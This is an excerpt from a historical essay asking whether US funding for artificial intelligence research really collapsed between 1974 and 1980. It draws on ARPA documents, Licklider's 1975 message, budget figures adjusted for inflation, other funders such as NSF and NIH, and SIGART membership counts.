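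This view and Haigh's both reject a general collapse, but Haigh writes about the size of the whole field, while the Council and Roland and Shiman write mainly about ARPA's money and the conditions attached to it. Both views could be right. They differ most over the leading laboratories, where Haigh allows that researchers were "perhaps" suffering and Roland and Shiman state that Heilmeier cut basic AI research. Someone who accepts Roland and Shiman's account could agree with every number in Haigh's column and still object to its title, because simply denying the winter makes those cuts easy to overlook.

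### The points in dispute

The three views part on these factual questions:

| Question | Standard story | Redirected money | Haigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did American funding for AI fall between 1974 and 1980, after inflation? | Yes, steeply | ARPA cut basic research and favoured applied work | He gives no budget figures |
| Did other sponsors replace what ARPA withdrew? | No, or not enough | Mostly left open | The NSF took on more basic research, but he does not say how much of it was AI |
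| Did the number of people in AI grow? | Little or not at all, if interest collapsed | Mostly left open | Yes, rapidly |
| Did the trouble spread beyond the leading laboratories? | Yes | ARPA's contractors felt it, with no firm claim about anyone else | Not broadly |
| Why did ARPA harden its terms? | Researchers had broken their promises | Congress and Heilmeier wanted military uses, and some projects had disappointed | Congress wanted military uses |
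| Did the Lighthill report reduce American funding? | Yes | Yes, for robotics, according to the Council | Unclear |

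## ARPA's spending on AI from 1969 to 1980

ARPA paid for most American AI research, so a general collapse in funding should show up in its spending. Its officials left good evidence of what they wanted from AI in the 1970s, but much poorer evidence of what they spent on it. They shifted money from basic research to military applications, let a large speech programme end and cut funding for robotics. In 1975 they decided not to cut the main AI budget, at least for the time being. But inflation was high, so a level budget bought less every year.

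### A budget line, a law and a new name

When Larry Roberts became director of IPTO in 1969, he set up a formal AI programme with its own subprogrammes and budget line. The National Research Council traces some of the later pressure on researchers to this change, because IPTO now had to justify the line to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress. Nobody had needed to account separately for AI spending when it was part of larger grants such as Project MAC's.

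Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment the same year. According to the Council, it was part of Public Law 91-121, the defence authorization act of 19 November 1969. *Creating the Needed Interface*, an online Telepolis article that covers the changes at ARPA, also gives 1969. Haigh's date of 1973 is therefore about four years too late, unless he meant a different law.

The amendment still allowed the Defense Department to pay for basic research with a direct military use, so accounts that describe it as a ban on all basic research exaggerate. But such a use was hard to show for a program that proved theorems.

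Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Defense Department kept its stricter policies, and in 1974 ARPA still behaved roughly as if the amendment were in force. Roberts recalled that the amendment made his office do a lot of paperwork and add development work to its research so that it could defend the mixture.

The nervousness lasted for years. Some members of Congress asked why the military was paying for research on games such as chess and checkers. In early 1975 Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO the year before, asked McCarthy whether Stanford's new proposal could leave out any mention of chess. McCarthy replied with a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the fruit fly of AI. He added that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a geneticist can't keep a thousand elephants in a bottle.

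The agency also changed its name from ARPA to DARPA, adding a D for "Defense". Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, dates the change to 1972. The new name reflected the same priorities as the Mansfield Amendment, but the renaming did not cut any grants. Heilmeier (2007), in an interview about his years as director, recalled that officials kept using both names, depending on the audience.

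### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier invented the liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA before he moved to the Pentagon. He remembered taking over ARPA in late 1974, though the usual date given is 1975. He read the agency's contracting documents closely and found that some previous directors had stopped reading them.

George Heilmeier called the questions he asked about each proposal the "Catechism". In the 2007 version, researchers had to explain without jargon what they were trying to do, how people already did it, what was new in their approach and why it might succeed. They also had to say what difference complete success would make to national security, what the risks were, how long the work would take, what it would cost, and what the "midterm and final exams" would be.

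The question about national security was the awkward one for AI. Researchers could easily explain what was new about a method of proving theorems, but explaining its military use was much harder. Another list of Heilmeier's questions omits the national security question, so he may have revised the list later. But he was certainly asking something similar at the time. In DARPA's statement to Congress for fiscal 1978, the director asked four questions about his own programme, including what difference success would make.

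When the interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, Heilmeier said he didn't really remember and thought it would be better to ask how many had changed. His answer fits the orders he gave about AI in 1975, though a former director would naturally prefer to be remembered for improving projects than for canceling them.

His stories about researchers are less reliable. He elsewhere remembered a delegation asking him to give them money without asking questions, but in the 2007 interview he described a single visitor, whom he politely thanked. These may have been two separate events. Both versions show his irritation at what he saw as a sense of entitlement, but they are poor evidence of what any particular laboratory said to him.

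Skinner takes a kinder view of Heilmeier than most AI researchers did. She calls the period a crisis in research funding, but describes him as a mediator who worked effectively with the field's leaders and kept AI acceptable to the Pentagon. Licklider, who had to work for him, was less sure this would succeed.

### Licklider's message of April 1975

Licklider began a long message to ARPA's AI researchers on Easter Sunday, 30 March 1975. He held it back until he had met Heilmeier on Monday, added what he learned, and sent it on Wednesday. In *Easter Message*, Licklider (1975) warned that ARPA's leaders increasingly undervalued basic research. They wanted work on specific military problems, preferably with a "buyer" in the armed services ready to take over the results.

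The message went to McCarthy at Stanford, Newell at Carnegie Mellon, Patrick Winston at MIT, Nils Nilsson at SRI and Saul Amarel at Rutgers University, among others. Copies survive in the files of more than one recipient. The message is the best document on ARPA and AI in these years, because the official in charge of the budget wrote it at the time to tell his contractors what to expect.

Licklider estimated that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic research in AI over more than ten years. He thought it natural for a new director to ask what national defence had got for the money. Most people who heard that question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO answered that AI research had produced much of time-sharing, several standard programming techniques, and a few programs with expert skills, such as DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Licklider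 suspected that defence officials were really asking where the intelligent weapons were.

IPTO struggled to give them an answer they would like. That spring it drew up a list of AI results that the Defense Department was already using. One was a computer-controlled mechanical arm, but IPTO named no military service among its users, which were the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, SRI, General Motors, the National Bureau of Standards and three universities.

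Heilmeier was much more specific at the Monday meeting. He said ARPA no longer wanted to fund open-ended AI research and would redirect most of the AI work it paid for toward testing whether the field could meet real military needs. ARPA also wanted the National Science Foundation or another agency to take over basic AI research, or at least pay a fairer share. IPTO's planners also thought it unsound for one agency to provide so much of the field's support, perhaps three-quarters.

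The instruction about money was more reassuring. IPTO was "for the time being" not to reduce its overall budget for "Intelligent Systems", as its paperwork now called the AI programme, but the same amount also had to pay for some applications. Heilmeier had not said how IPTO should divide the money, and Licklider expected him to specify the split if the change went too slowly.

The level total did not include Intelligent Terminals, a new line of work planned to start in fiscal 1976. ARPA may therefore have planned to spend more on Intelligent Systems as a whole in 1976 than in 1975, while asking its basic researchers to manage with less.

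IPTO would also extend some contracts for only about six months during the redirection. Carnegie Mellon had been used to knowing its funding three years ahead, and a group in that position could lose most of its security even if its funding wasn't cut.

Licklider expected basic research to fare worse than the instruction about the total suggests. He predicted "major deferrals" in all of IPTO's basic programmes, but did not yet know whether these were a precaution against cuts by Congress or a way of moving money into applications. He thought IPTO might have to live with "a level or declining budget" for a while. The message is good evidence that ARPA did not order a general cut in AI in the spring of 1975, but it can't show that the budget stayed level until 1980.

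It also bears on why ARPA became harder to please. Licklider described a complaint that ten years of research had produced too little the military could use. He never mentioned the Lighthill report or said that any laboratory had broken a promise, though he may have been sparing his readers' feelings because he needed their help. Even if the field had kept all its scientific promises, it could have been in much the same trouble with Heilmeier.

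Licklider disagreed with much of the new policy but conceded that basic science at ARPA had probably been "playing so much to itself". He proposed that IPTO build up a group of contractors to turn university research into working military systems, and hoped that successes would eventually bring larger budgets for basic research too.

Some historians say that Heilmeier drove Licklider out of ARPA. Their quarrel can't have encouraged him to stay, but Licklider told the researchers that he had already been thinking of returning to MIT in September. He worried that Heilmeier would fill the vacancy with someone strongly committed to applications. The job went to Licklider's deputy, Dave Russell, an army colonel with a doctorate in physics, who saw no contradiction in tying research directly to military missions.

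### How a level budget can still be a cut

A level budget can still hurt basic research if applied work takes a larger share of it or inflation reduces what it buys.

Basic research received 60 percent of IPTO's whole budget at the start of the decade and 42 percent in fiscal 1980. If an agency spent $10 million on AI in both 1974 and 1980 and divided it in those proportions, its spending on basic research would fall from $6 million to $4.2 million. Nobody has shown that AI followed IPTO's overall shares exactly, but they give a reasonable idea of the size of the change.

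The US consumer price index rose from an average of 49.3 in 1974 to 82.4 in 1980, so a budget that stayed level in dollars lost about 40 percent of its buying power.

| | 1974 | 1980, nominal | 1980, in 1974 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $6.0 million | $4.2 million | $2.5 million |
| Applied research | $4.0 million | $5.8 million | $3.5 million |
| Total | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $6.0 million |

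In this example, basic research loses 30 percent of its nominal budget and 58 percent of its real budget, even though the total nominal budget is not cut. Applied research gains in nominal terms, but its budget still buys less in 1980 than in 1974. The agency would have needed to spend about $16.7 million in 1980 to match the purchasing power of its 1974 budget.

The example probably exaggerates what happened to any particular laboratory. Consumer prices are only a rough guide to the cost of research, because the price of a given amount of computing was falling. ARPA also held IPTO's budget level under Heilmeier but not for the whole period, and between 1975 and 1977 a level budget lost only about 11 percent of its buying power. But the example explains how an official could truthfully say that he had not cut AI while a researcher truthfully said that there was much less money for the work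 he wanted to do.

### Which work ARPA still wanted

Stanford's dealings with ARPA in 1975 show how the policy affected one laboratory. They began well in February, when McCarthy thanked Licklider for his detailed comments on a draft proposal and said his group leaders now understood what they had to do to get ARPA's support. One of them said the comments had "restored his faith in the government". McCarthy promised a new introduction that people outside computer science could follow.

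Russell, Heart and Sher (1975), a file of messages and papers that McCarthy received from ARPA and its contractors, contains two replies to the revised proposal. On 25 August McCarthy learned that Stanford had asked for considerably more than ARPA had budgeted or had available. ARPA's headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because work on mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems", but the new direction of the laboratory's computer vision research looked "very helpful". Two days later, Russell wrote that a final decision would have to wait for a budget review with Heilmeier on 3 September.

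Theory became hard to fund, while vision research could keep its support if the researchers adapted it, as one would expect from Heilmeier's instructions. But the replies don't show that Stanford's total funding fell, because a laboratory can ask for far more than the agency has and still receive as much as it did the year before.

Researchers whose skills suited the military did better. Heilmeier gave IPTO a list of useful things it could do, including getting computers to read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech, and help with sonar and command and control. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford already had an AI approach to interpreting underwater sound, in a project called HASP, and IPTO was "buying in" to it. Three years later, in its budget statement for fiscal 1979, DARPA listed automatic Morse interpretation among the programmes it had successfully handed over to others.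 It also listed as an achievement a way to query command-and-control databases in ordinary English.

Newell, at Carnegie Mellon, remembered Heilmeier mainly as a threat. The abstract of Norberg's interview with Newell describes "attempts to cut back artificial intelligence" and mentions in particular speech recognition, the area where ARPA withdrew most visibly.

### The speech programme

Roberts started Speech Understanding Research (SUR) in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had published a furious letter in 1969 about people who believed such systems were possible. As Roberts remembered it, Pierce said that a computer could never understand human speech.

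The aim was to understand continuous speech, in which people run their words together. Existing systems could recognize a few hundred words if the speaker paused between them. Roberts wanted a system that would handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to accept a target of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

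Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with a second five-year programme. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, the System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman. A few other institutions had smaller contracts.

The groups tried very different methods. In Carnegie Mellon's HEARSAY-II, separate parts of the program, each with its own kind of knowledge, shared their guesses through a common database called a blackboard. Another Carnegie Mellon system, DRAGON, used statistical models called hidden Markov models, which treat speech sounds as evidence about a sequence of states that can't be observed directly, and calculate the most probable sequence. A later writer described this approach as "Nothing but numbers," and it was far from the mainstream of AI at Carnegie Mellon.

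When the five years were up, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated HEARSAY-I and HARPY, which was DRAGON's successor. Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a system called Hear What I Mean. SRI and the System Development Corporation had built a system together, but nobody tested it. HARPY came closest to the original goals and, according to the National Research Council, may have exceeded them.

People argued bitterly over whether it had really done so, because nobody had worked out the details of the tests in 1971. The target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject did not specify, for example, how many words could be possible at each point in a sentence. A computer has a much easier job if the rules of the task allow only ten than if they allow 500, even when the vocabulary is the same size. A system could therefore pass one reasonable test and fail another. Some researchers, including some of ARPA's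 own managers, concluded that the programme had failed.

ARPA let the speech understanding programme end without the second five years. Licklider said in 1988 that it had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device. He also thought that speech understanding had been somewhat ahead of its time. He was not neutral, since he had helped to set the objectives. But a programme that met a modest technical target and still had no military customer was the kind that Heilmeier's questions would screen out.

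According to an account that goes back to Crevier's book, ARPA cancelled Carnegie Mellon's speech grant in 1974. This date is almost certainly wrong. In April 1975 Licklider described speech understanding as a current programme. Heilmeier had been very unenthusiastic about it, but had changed his mind in the previous few days and put it on his list of useful work, provided that the military had a clear use for it. Carnegie Mellon then took part in the demonstrations at the end of the five-year programme. DARPA's statement for fiscal 1978 listed speech understanding under "Programs Terminated", along with an X-ray laser and a liquid-propellant gun. ARPA may have threatened or trimmed a contract in 1974, but the programme ran until 1976.

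The end of SUR is also consistent with the level AI budget of 1975. Licklider listed speech processing and Intelligent Systems as separate programmes, so the instruction to protect the total for Intelligent Systems did not cover speech. If speech understanding counts as AI, ARPA's spending on AI could fall by up to $3 million a year without any cut to the budget line that Heilmeier had promised to keep level. That was a large sum, since ARPA's $50 million for AI over more than ten years averages less than $5 million a year.

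Speech research continued elsewhere. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon, earned their doctorates in 1975 and joined IBM, which was still funding speech recognition. They later started Dragon Systems, whose software grew directly out of the SUR work. ARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

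### Robots at SRI

ARPA also withdrew money from robotics, and SRI suffered most because it had committed so heavily to the field. SRI's group wanted to build machines that could gather information in a hostile environment. Its robot, Shakey, needed new methods for planning, vision and understanding language, and some of these outlasted the robot, notably the planning system STRIPS.

None of this satisfied ARPA officials once they expected military results. According to the National Research Council, they moved money out of robotics after the Lighthill report and the American Study Group, the Defense Department's review of ARPA's AI programme, raised doubts about the field. The Council gives no amount or exact date, so it is impossible to say how much SRI lost.

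SRI kept some of its ARPA money for AI. It was one of the main contractors for the Speech Understanding Research (SUR) program until 1976, and Nilsson was on Licklider's mailing list in 1975. Researchers who wanted to build robots at SRI would have been right to call the loss of funding a collapse, although its speech researchers still had a contract for another year or two.

### The yearly figures

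The available figures do not form a yearly series for AI. They cover different things, and several are plans rather than records of spending. None are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | ARPA's AI programme, year by year | No figures | |
| 1971–1976 | Speech Understanding Research | $3 million a year, planned | National Research Council |
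| More than ten years to April 1975 | Basic research in AI | More than $50 million in total | Licklider |
| Fiscal 1975 and 1976 | Intelligent Systems, without Intelligent Terminals | Same amount planned for both years, but no figure | Licklider |
| Fiscal 1977 | Computer and Communications Sciences | $14.3 million, actual | DARPA |
| Fiscal 1978 | The same line | $17.7 million, estimate | DARPA |
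| Fiscal 1979 | The same line | $17.2 million, estimate | DARPA |
| Fiscal 1980 | The same line | $20.1 million, estimate | DARPA |

Even the $50 million is uncertain. IPTO's notes for an AI plan, written about a month after Licklider's message, put ARPA's investment at more than $35 million. Both figures are minimums, so both could be true, but the gap shows how loosely IPTO's staff counted AI spending.

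The figures for 1977 to 1980 come closest to forming a series. In 1975 the Computer and Communications Sciences budget line contained Intelligent Systems, image understanding and new kinds of computer memory, so it included most of IPTO's basic research in AI and some work that was not AI. It did not include some applied projects that AI researchers did for ARPA, which were funded from budgets for command and control or sonar.

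Between fiscal 1977 and the estimate for fiscal 1980, this line grew by 40 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent between 1977 and 1980, so nearly all of the growth was inflation. ARPA expected its total budget to grow by 70 percent, from $235 million to $400 million, which would have reduced the line's share from about 6 percent to 5 percent. The agency was spending its new money on things like lasers, aircraft and surveillance satellites. Funding for basic computing research doesn't appear to have collapsed in these years, or to have recovered from whatever had happened before 1977.

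ARPA spent far more on AI during the boom of the 1980s than it had in the 1970s. In 1984 it spent $21.6 million on basic AI research and another $56 million on applied AI, according to figures that the National Research Council reprints.

The Council's finding that ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much" fits these figures, but it can't fill the gaps in them, since it probably describes Roberts's years as director. The Council doesn't mention correcting for inflation. Prices rose by about a fifth between 1969 and 1973, so a grant that stayed level lost about 17 percent of its buying power. The finding also leaves out a second tier of universities that had ARPA support for AI, including Rutgers, Illinois, Texas and at least six others.

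Other fields, like AI, lost ARPA funding in real terms. Robert Fossum, who succeeded Heilmeier in 1977, told Congress in 1981 that ARPA's whole budget, corrected for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976 and had still not returned to its 1970 level by 1979. Heilmeier remembered having to "fight for every dollar" because Congress wanted to reduce defence spending and some members would rather fund weapons than research. Some of the funding pressure that AI researchers took as a judgement on their field therefore also affected ARPA's other contractors.

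Robert Kahn, who had worked on ARPA's computer networks, took over IPTO in 1979 on the condition that its budget would grow. He particularly wanted to restore funding for basic research. By 1982 IPTO's budget had reached $82 million.

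## Other American funders of AI in the 1970s

The money ARPA withheld would have mattered less to the field if other funders had replaced it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA, the Navy and several companies paid for some AI research in the 1970s. Some clearly increased their spending, but from a small base, and they often wanted different work from what ARPA had dropped.

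### How much there was to replace

In May 1975 IPTO's planners estimated ARPA's share of the field's support at "75% ?". The question mark is theirs, and they showed no calculation. They also had a reason to prefer a high number, because they were trying, with help from the White House's budget office, to get other agencies to pay more.

If the guess was right, ARPA supplied $3 of every $4 spent on AI. If it had cut its spending by 10 percent, or 30 cents, the other funders would have had to increase theirs by 30 percent, from $1 to $1.30, to keep the total level. In general, if ARPA's share is *s* and it cuts its spending by a fraction *c*, the others must increase theirs by a fraction *c* × *s* / (1 − *s*), which is 3*c* when ARPA's share is 75 percent.

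| ARPA's share of the field's support | Growth needed elsewhere if ARPA cuts 10% | If it cuts a third | If it cuts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 30% | 100% | 150% |
| 85% | 57% | 189% | 283% |

Inflation made this harder, since prices rose by about 13 percent between 1975 and 1977. If ARPA's AI spending stayed level over those two years, the other funders would have had to increase theirs by about half to preserve the field's total buying power.

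### The National Science Foundation

ARPA preferred that the NSF take over basic AI research. According to the National Research Council, the NSF had already inherited several of the Defense Department's basic research programmes in computer science because of the Mansfield Amendment. The Council does not say how much of that work was AI.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) writes in *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* that it has funded AI since the 1960s, and its support seems to have grown in the 1970s. The agency's own account of its robotics funding, Robohub's *NSF's 40-year history supporting US robotics research* (2014), dates the first grant with "robot" in its title to 1972. The $39,300 grant went to Laurent Siklossy at the University of Texas at Austin for work on problem solving, theorem proving and guiding robots. The NSF's robotics funding increased in the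 mid-1970s, with projects on welding robots and on mechanical arms that could pick a part out of a box, identify it by sight and turn it the right way round for an assembly line.

SRI suffered more than any other laboratory when ARPA stopped funding robotics, but it found some other money for robots and built one of those arms. The NSF, however, wanted to make American factories more productive, so SRI researchers who wanted to keep building a robot that explored its surroundings could not simply resubmit their old proposal there.

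By 1980 the NSF had a programme called Intelligent Systems, which Feigenbaum (1980) called "vigorous and growing" in *Stanford University Medical Experimental Computer Resource*, an application for NIH funding. He admitted that this part of the application was pure advocacy, but the reviewers included people who would have known if the NSF was cutting back.

The main problem with NSF grants was that they were small. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum recalled that from 1965 to the early 1970s the most anyone could expect from the NSF was $50,000 to $75,000 a year, and that a typical grant was $25,000 or $35,000. Even a large grant paid for only about one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary. He called this "peanuts" for anyone building big experimental systems. ARPA budgeted $1.25 million for McCarthy's laboratory in the year to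 July 1974, according to *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Programming, and Network Protocols* (Earnest, 1974). That was about as much as forty typical NSF grants.

The NSF also relied on outside reviewers, who disagreed about computer science. Feigenbaum served on an advisory board there and saw proposals that one reviewer had rated excellent and another terrible, which gave them middling average scores. An agency that works this way will struggle to put a million dollars a year into one AI laboratory. But $30,000 was useful to a lecturer working on a theoretical problem at a university that had never had an ARPA contract. Growth at the NSF could therefore have helped the wider field a lot while doing little for the leading laboratories.

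### Medical money and SUMEX

NIH could make larger grants. In 1973, its division for expensive shared equipment began to fund SUMEX-AIM, a national computer for AI in medicine. The machine was at Stanford, but researchers elsewhere had half of its capacity and reached it over the early computer networks. Rindfleisch, the project's director, writes in *SUMEX-AIM Resource* that NIH funded it until 1992.

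The best-known project to use SUMEX was MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections and recommending drugs, which researchers at Stanford had started in 1972. At the University of Pittsburgh, a physician and a computer scientist used SUMEX to develop INTERNIST, a program for difficult diagnoses across internal medicine. A group at Rutgers worked on glaucoma.

Four of the projects that Rindfleisch lists joined in October 1973. Eight had joined by the end of 1975, and at least fourteen by the end of 1978. The list comes from a 1980 report and seems to include only projects that were still active, so it probably undercounts the early projects. But it is hard to attribute such a large increase to the undercount alone, and the increase happened during the years of the supposed winter.

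The money was also substantial. Feigenbaum recalled that SUMEX and the chemistry program DENDRAL together received "easily a million dollars a year" from NIH. The SUMEX grant applications are consistent with his recollection. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist and SUMEX's first head, requested $5.2 million over five years from August 1978 in *S U Medical EXperimental Computer Resource (SUMEX)*. Feigenbaum requested $6.8 million over five years from August 1981 in the next application, which had the same title. Both figures are amounts requested, not awarded, and exclude the university's overheads.

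The second request was 32 percent larger than the first, but prices had risen by about 36 percent between 1977 and 1980. It would have started two years before the period in the first request ended, which suggests that NIH had agreed to only three of the five years first requested. NIH's support for SUMEX grew from nothing to about a million dollars a year in the 1970s, but by the end of the decade its managers were asking for only enough to roughly keep up with inflation.

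Not all of this money paid for AI research in the narrow sense. In the first year of the 1981 budget, 35 percent was for equipment, and the projects that used SUMEX had to find their own grants to pay their researchers. Free time on a large computer was still very valuable, because one machine could cost as much as a laboratory's annual budget.

NIH could replace ARPA as a funder for only some researchers. A researcher could make a good case for NIH to support a program that diagnosed infections, but almost no case for one that proved theorems.

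### NASA and the Navy

NASA helped to start DENDRAL with a grant in 1965, because it expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. ARPA funded the project later. In 1973–74 NASA was still among the agencies supporting AI-related work at Stanford, where researchers were analysing pictures of Mars. Without yearly figures, it is impossible to say whether NASA's spending on AI rose or fell over the decade.

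The same is true of the Office of Naval Research, an early backer of Newell and Simon. The Navy set it up in 1946 to continue its wartime work with scientists, according to the National Research Council. In the years Feigenbaum described to Aspray, the office's computer science official, Marvin Denicoff, funded researchers both inside and outside ARPA's circle, but always in small amounts. Feigenbaum admired him but never applied, because he always needed larger sums.

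Denicoff thought so highly of ARPA's abandoned speech programme that late in the decade he persuaded Robert Kahn, the new head of IPTO, to have ARPA pay for a study of what the programme had achieved. The Navy's office published the results in 1979 and 1980, but nothing suggests that the Navy tried to take over the speech research itself.

### Companies

Corporate interest in AI revived late in the decade. IBM had long since lost interest in AI more broadly, but it kept a strong speech recognition group through the 1970s. The group was patient by company standards, working with one program that needed about an hour of computing to decode a single sentence. James and Janet Baker left IBM in 1979 for Verbex, a speech company owned by Exxon, because they thought IBM was too slow to sell simpler systems.

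In 1980 Feigenbaum reported that IBM had restarted its AI work. Texas Instruments had formed a substantial AI group about two years earlier, and so had Schlumberger, which provides technical services to oil companies. The new genetic engineering firms were also becoming interested in AI.

Less is known about Bell Laboratories and Xerox. Bell had worked on speech since the 1950s, when its researchers built systems that recognized spoken digits, but no figures show whether that work grew in the 1970s. Xerox began supporting AI in the 1970s. It opened its Palo Alto Research Center in 1970 and hired some AI researchers, but its spending on AI is unknown.

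Apart from speech research and the work at Xerox, most of this funding came too late to help anyone who lost a grant in 1975. Companies also spent most of their research money on their own staff, so they could hire graduates of the leading laboratories but would not fund the laboratories themselves.

### Two groups at Stanford

Feigenbaum's group began inside McCarthy's laboratory and had its own budget from January 1970. According to Earnest, it received $200,000 from ARPA in 1973–74, less than a sixth of what McCarthy received. ARPA had funded McCarthy's laboratory continuously since 1963 and was by far its main supporter, though some people attached to the laboratory had other sponsors.

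The smaller group, Feigenbaum's Heuristic Programming Project at Stanford, had several funders. In a proposal from about 1977, it credited ARPA, NIH and the NSF with supporting twelve years of work. Its grants at about that time included $226,000 a year from ARPA, $214,000 from NIH for DENDRAL, and $75,000 from the NSF for a program that interpreted the structure of protein crystals. ARPA supplied about 44 percent of the total for these three grants, and its share would be smaller if SUMEX were counted. If ARPA had halved its support, the group would have lost about 22 percent of this income, compared with half for a laboratory that depended entirely on ARPA.

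Feigenbaum remembered the Heilmeier years as "rough", but he could not recall any budget cuts, or at most small ones. His ARPA funding rose by 13 percent in nominal terms between 1973–74 and 1976–77, but prices rose by about a quarter, so he lost roughly a tenth in real terms. He could easily have missed a cut of that size, or forgotten it by 1989.

His memory of the increases is less reliable. He said that during Licklider's second term at IPTO, Licklider told him to double his request, and that the budget rose from about $200,000 to $400,000 and eventually $800,000. But the main ARPA grant was still close to $200,000 in 1976–77, after Licklider had left. The doubling may have come later than he remembered, or the extra money may have come through separate contracts such as the sonar project HASP.

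Relying on several sponsors was hard work. Feigenbaum said that renewing an NIH grant took him half a year, while ARPA usually renewed its support routinely if its officials knew what he was doing. Relying on several sponsors also required research that chemists and doctors wanted, unlike McCarthy's work on formal reasoning.

The sponsors sometimes helped one another. Licklider let SUMEX join ARPA's network, and in return NIH let ARPA's researchers use the machine. When Steve Lukasik, ARPA's director in the early 1970s, asked what AI had done for him lately, the researchers' best answer was DENDRAL, which NASA had helped to start. As Feigenbaum remembered it, Lukasik told a meeting in about 1972 that a normal ARPA project fell to zero after five years, then drew a horizontal line across the board and said that this was AI. Feigenbaum conceded that other people would credit other programs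 with saving the field. But if he was even partly right, outside money helped to protect ARPA's own spending on AI as well as filling gaps.

### The first federal totals

Solid figures for total federal spending on AI start in 1984. The National Research Council reprints them from a 1992 study, both including and excluding ARPA's Strategic Computing programme.

| Federal funding for AI, in millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
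|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| With Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

By 1984 ARPA no longer dominated federal funding of basic AI research. It spent $21.6 million, or 49 percent of the federal total, while other military agencies spent $10.5 million and civilian agencies spent $12 million. If IPTO's guess of 75 percent for 1975 was roughly right, the other agencies' spending had grown much faster than ARPA's since then.

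This does not show when they grew. Suppose they spent $2 million between them in 1975. They could have reached $22.5 million in 1984 by growing 31 percent a year, in which case they were already spending almost $8 million in 1980 and had probably made up for much of whatever ARPA withheld. Or they could have stayed at $2 million until 1980 and then grown by 83 percent a year. That would be very fast growth, but federal AI funding outside Strategic Computing did rise by 66 percent between 1984 and 1985. The first path would be strong evidence against a general collapse, while the second would fit the standard story quite well.

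The comparison has other weaknesses. IPTO's guess covered all funding for the field, which may have included money from companies, while the later totals cover only federal funding. AI had become fashionable by 1984, so officials had more reason to use the label. The Council calls the budget categories "somewhat arbitrary" and open to political influence.

Nobody has compiled a total for American spending on AI in any year from 1970 to 1983. There is no yearly series for AI at the NSF, NIH, NASA or the Office of Naval Research in the 1970s, and none for company research. Someone could build part of one from old grant lists, but would first have to decide what to count. A search for "robot" would find Siklossy's 1972 grant but miss most of the grants for theorem proving. SUMEX could count either as several million dollars of AI funding or as a computer that NIH bought for doctors.

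## The size of the AI research community in the 1970s

Nobody counted AI researchers in the 1970s, but SIGART's membership and the numbers of conference papers, textbooks and printed uses of the phrase "artificial intelligence" all increased during the supposed winter. These are indirect measures of the community's size, and each could have risen for reasons that had little to do with research.

### The members of SIGART

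Haigh's main proxy for the size of the community is the membership of SIGART, a group that AI enthusiasts set up within the ACM in 1966. According to his column in Communications of the ACM, SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. That works out at about 19 percent growth a year up to 1973 and 23 percent a year afterwards, so membership grew faster in the years that should have been the worst for AI.

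A count from the time does not fit this pattern. In SIGART's newsletter for December 1973, the editor, Steve Coles of SRI, announced an online directory of "our 1831 members". He had picked up a computer tape of the membership at ACM headquarters in New York, so his figure was probably accurate. A digit may be wrong in the scan of the issue, but 1,241 and 1,831 differ by two digits. The two counts may also cover different months or different people, since SIGART admitted people who did not belong to the ACM.

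If Coles was right, SIGART's membership grew by well over 20 percent a year until the end of 1973 and by only 15 or 16 percent a year after that. It still almost doubled in the next four and a half years. But growth would have slowed at about the time when, according to the standard story, AI got into trouble, whereas Haigh writes that the group was growing faster than ever.

Joining cost ACM members only $3 a year and everyone else $5, and included a newsletter that was not all about research. Computer chess took up about 22 of the roughly 58 pages in the December 1973 issue, which also had an item on AI in the movies. A programmer who liked chess could therefore have found membership worthwhile without ever doing any AI.

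According to SIGART's newsletter for October 1972, a chapter on the San Francisco Peninsula had held evening meetings almost every month since June 1971, on subjects from robot planning to computer music. In 1975 Jack Minker of the University of Maryland wrote to SIGART's members asking them to support moving that year's international AI conference out of the Soviet Union, because of how the country treated scientists who wanted to emigrate. About 500 sent back cards in support, according to McCarthy's *Participation of a Would-Be Emigrant in a Scientific Conference* (1975). SIGART probably had about 2,000 members by then, so roughly a quarter of them replied in support.

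McCarthy also wrote that most AI researchers belonged to SIGART. If so, a large fall in the number of researchers should have reduced its membership, unless onlookers joined faster than researchers left.

The newsletter came out less often as the membership grew. dblp's *Intelligence*, a bibliography page titled after the newsletter's later name, lists six issues a year from 1973 to 1975, five in 1976, four each in 1977 and 1978, and none in 1979. The editors were researchers with other jobs, so they may just have been busy. But the decline makes the newsletter a less likely reason for so many people to join.

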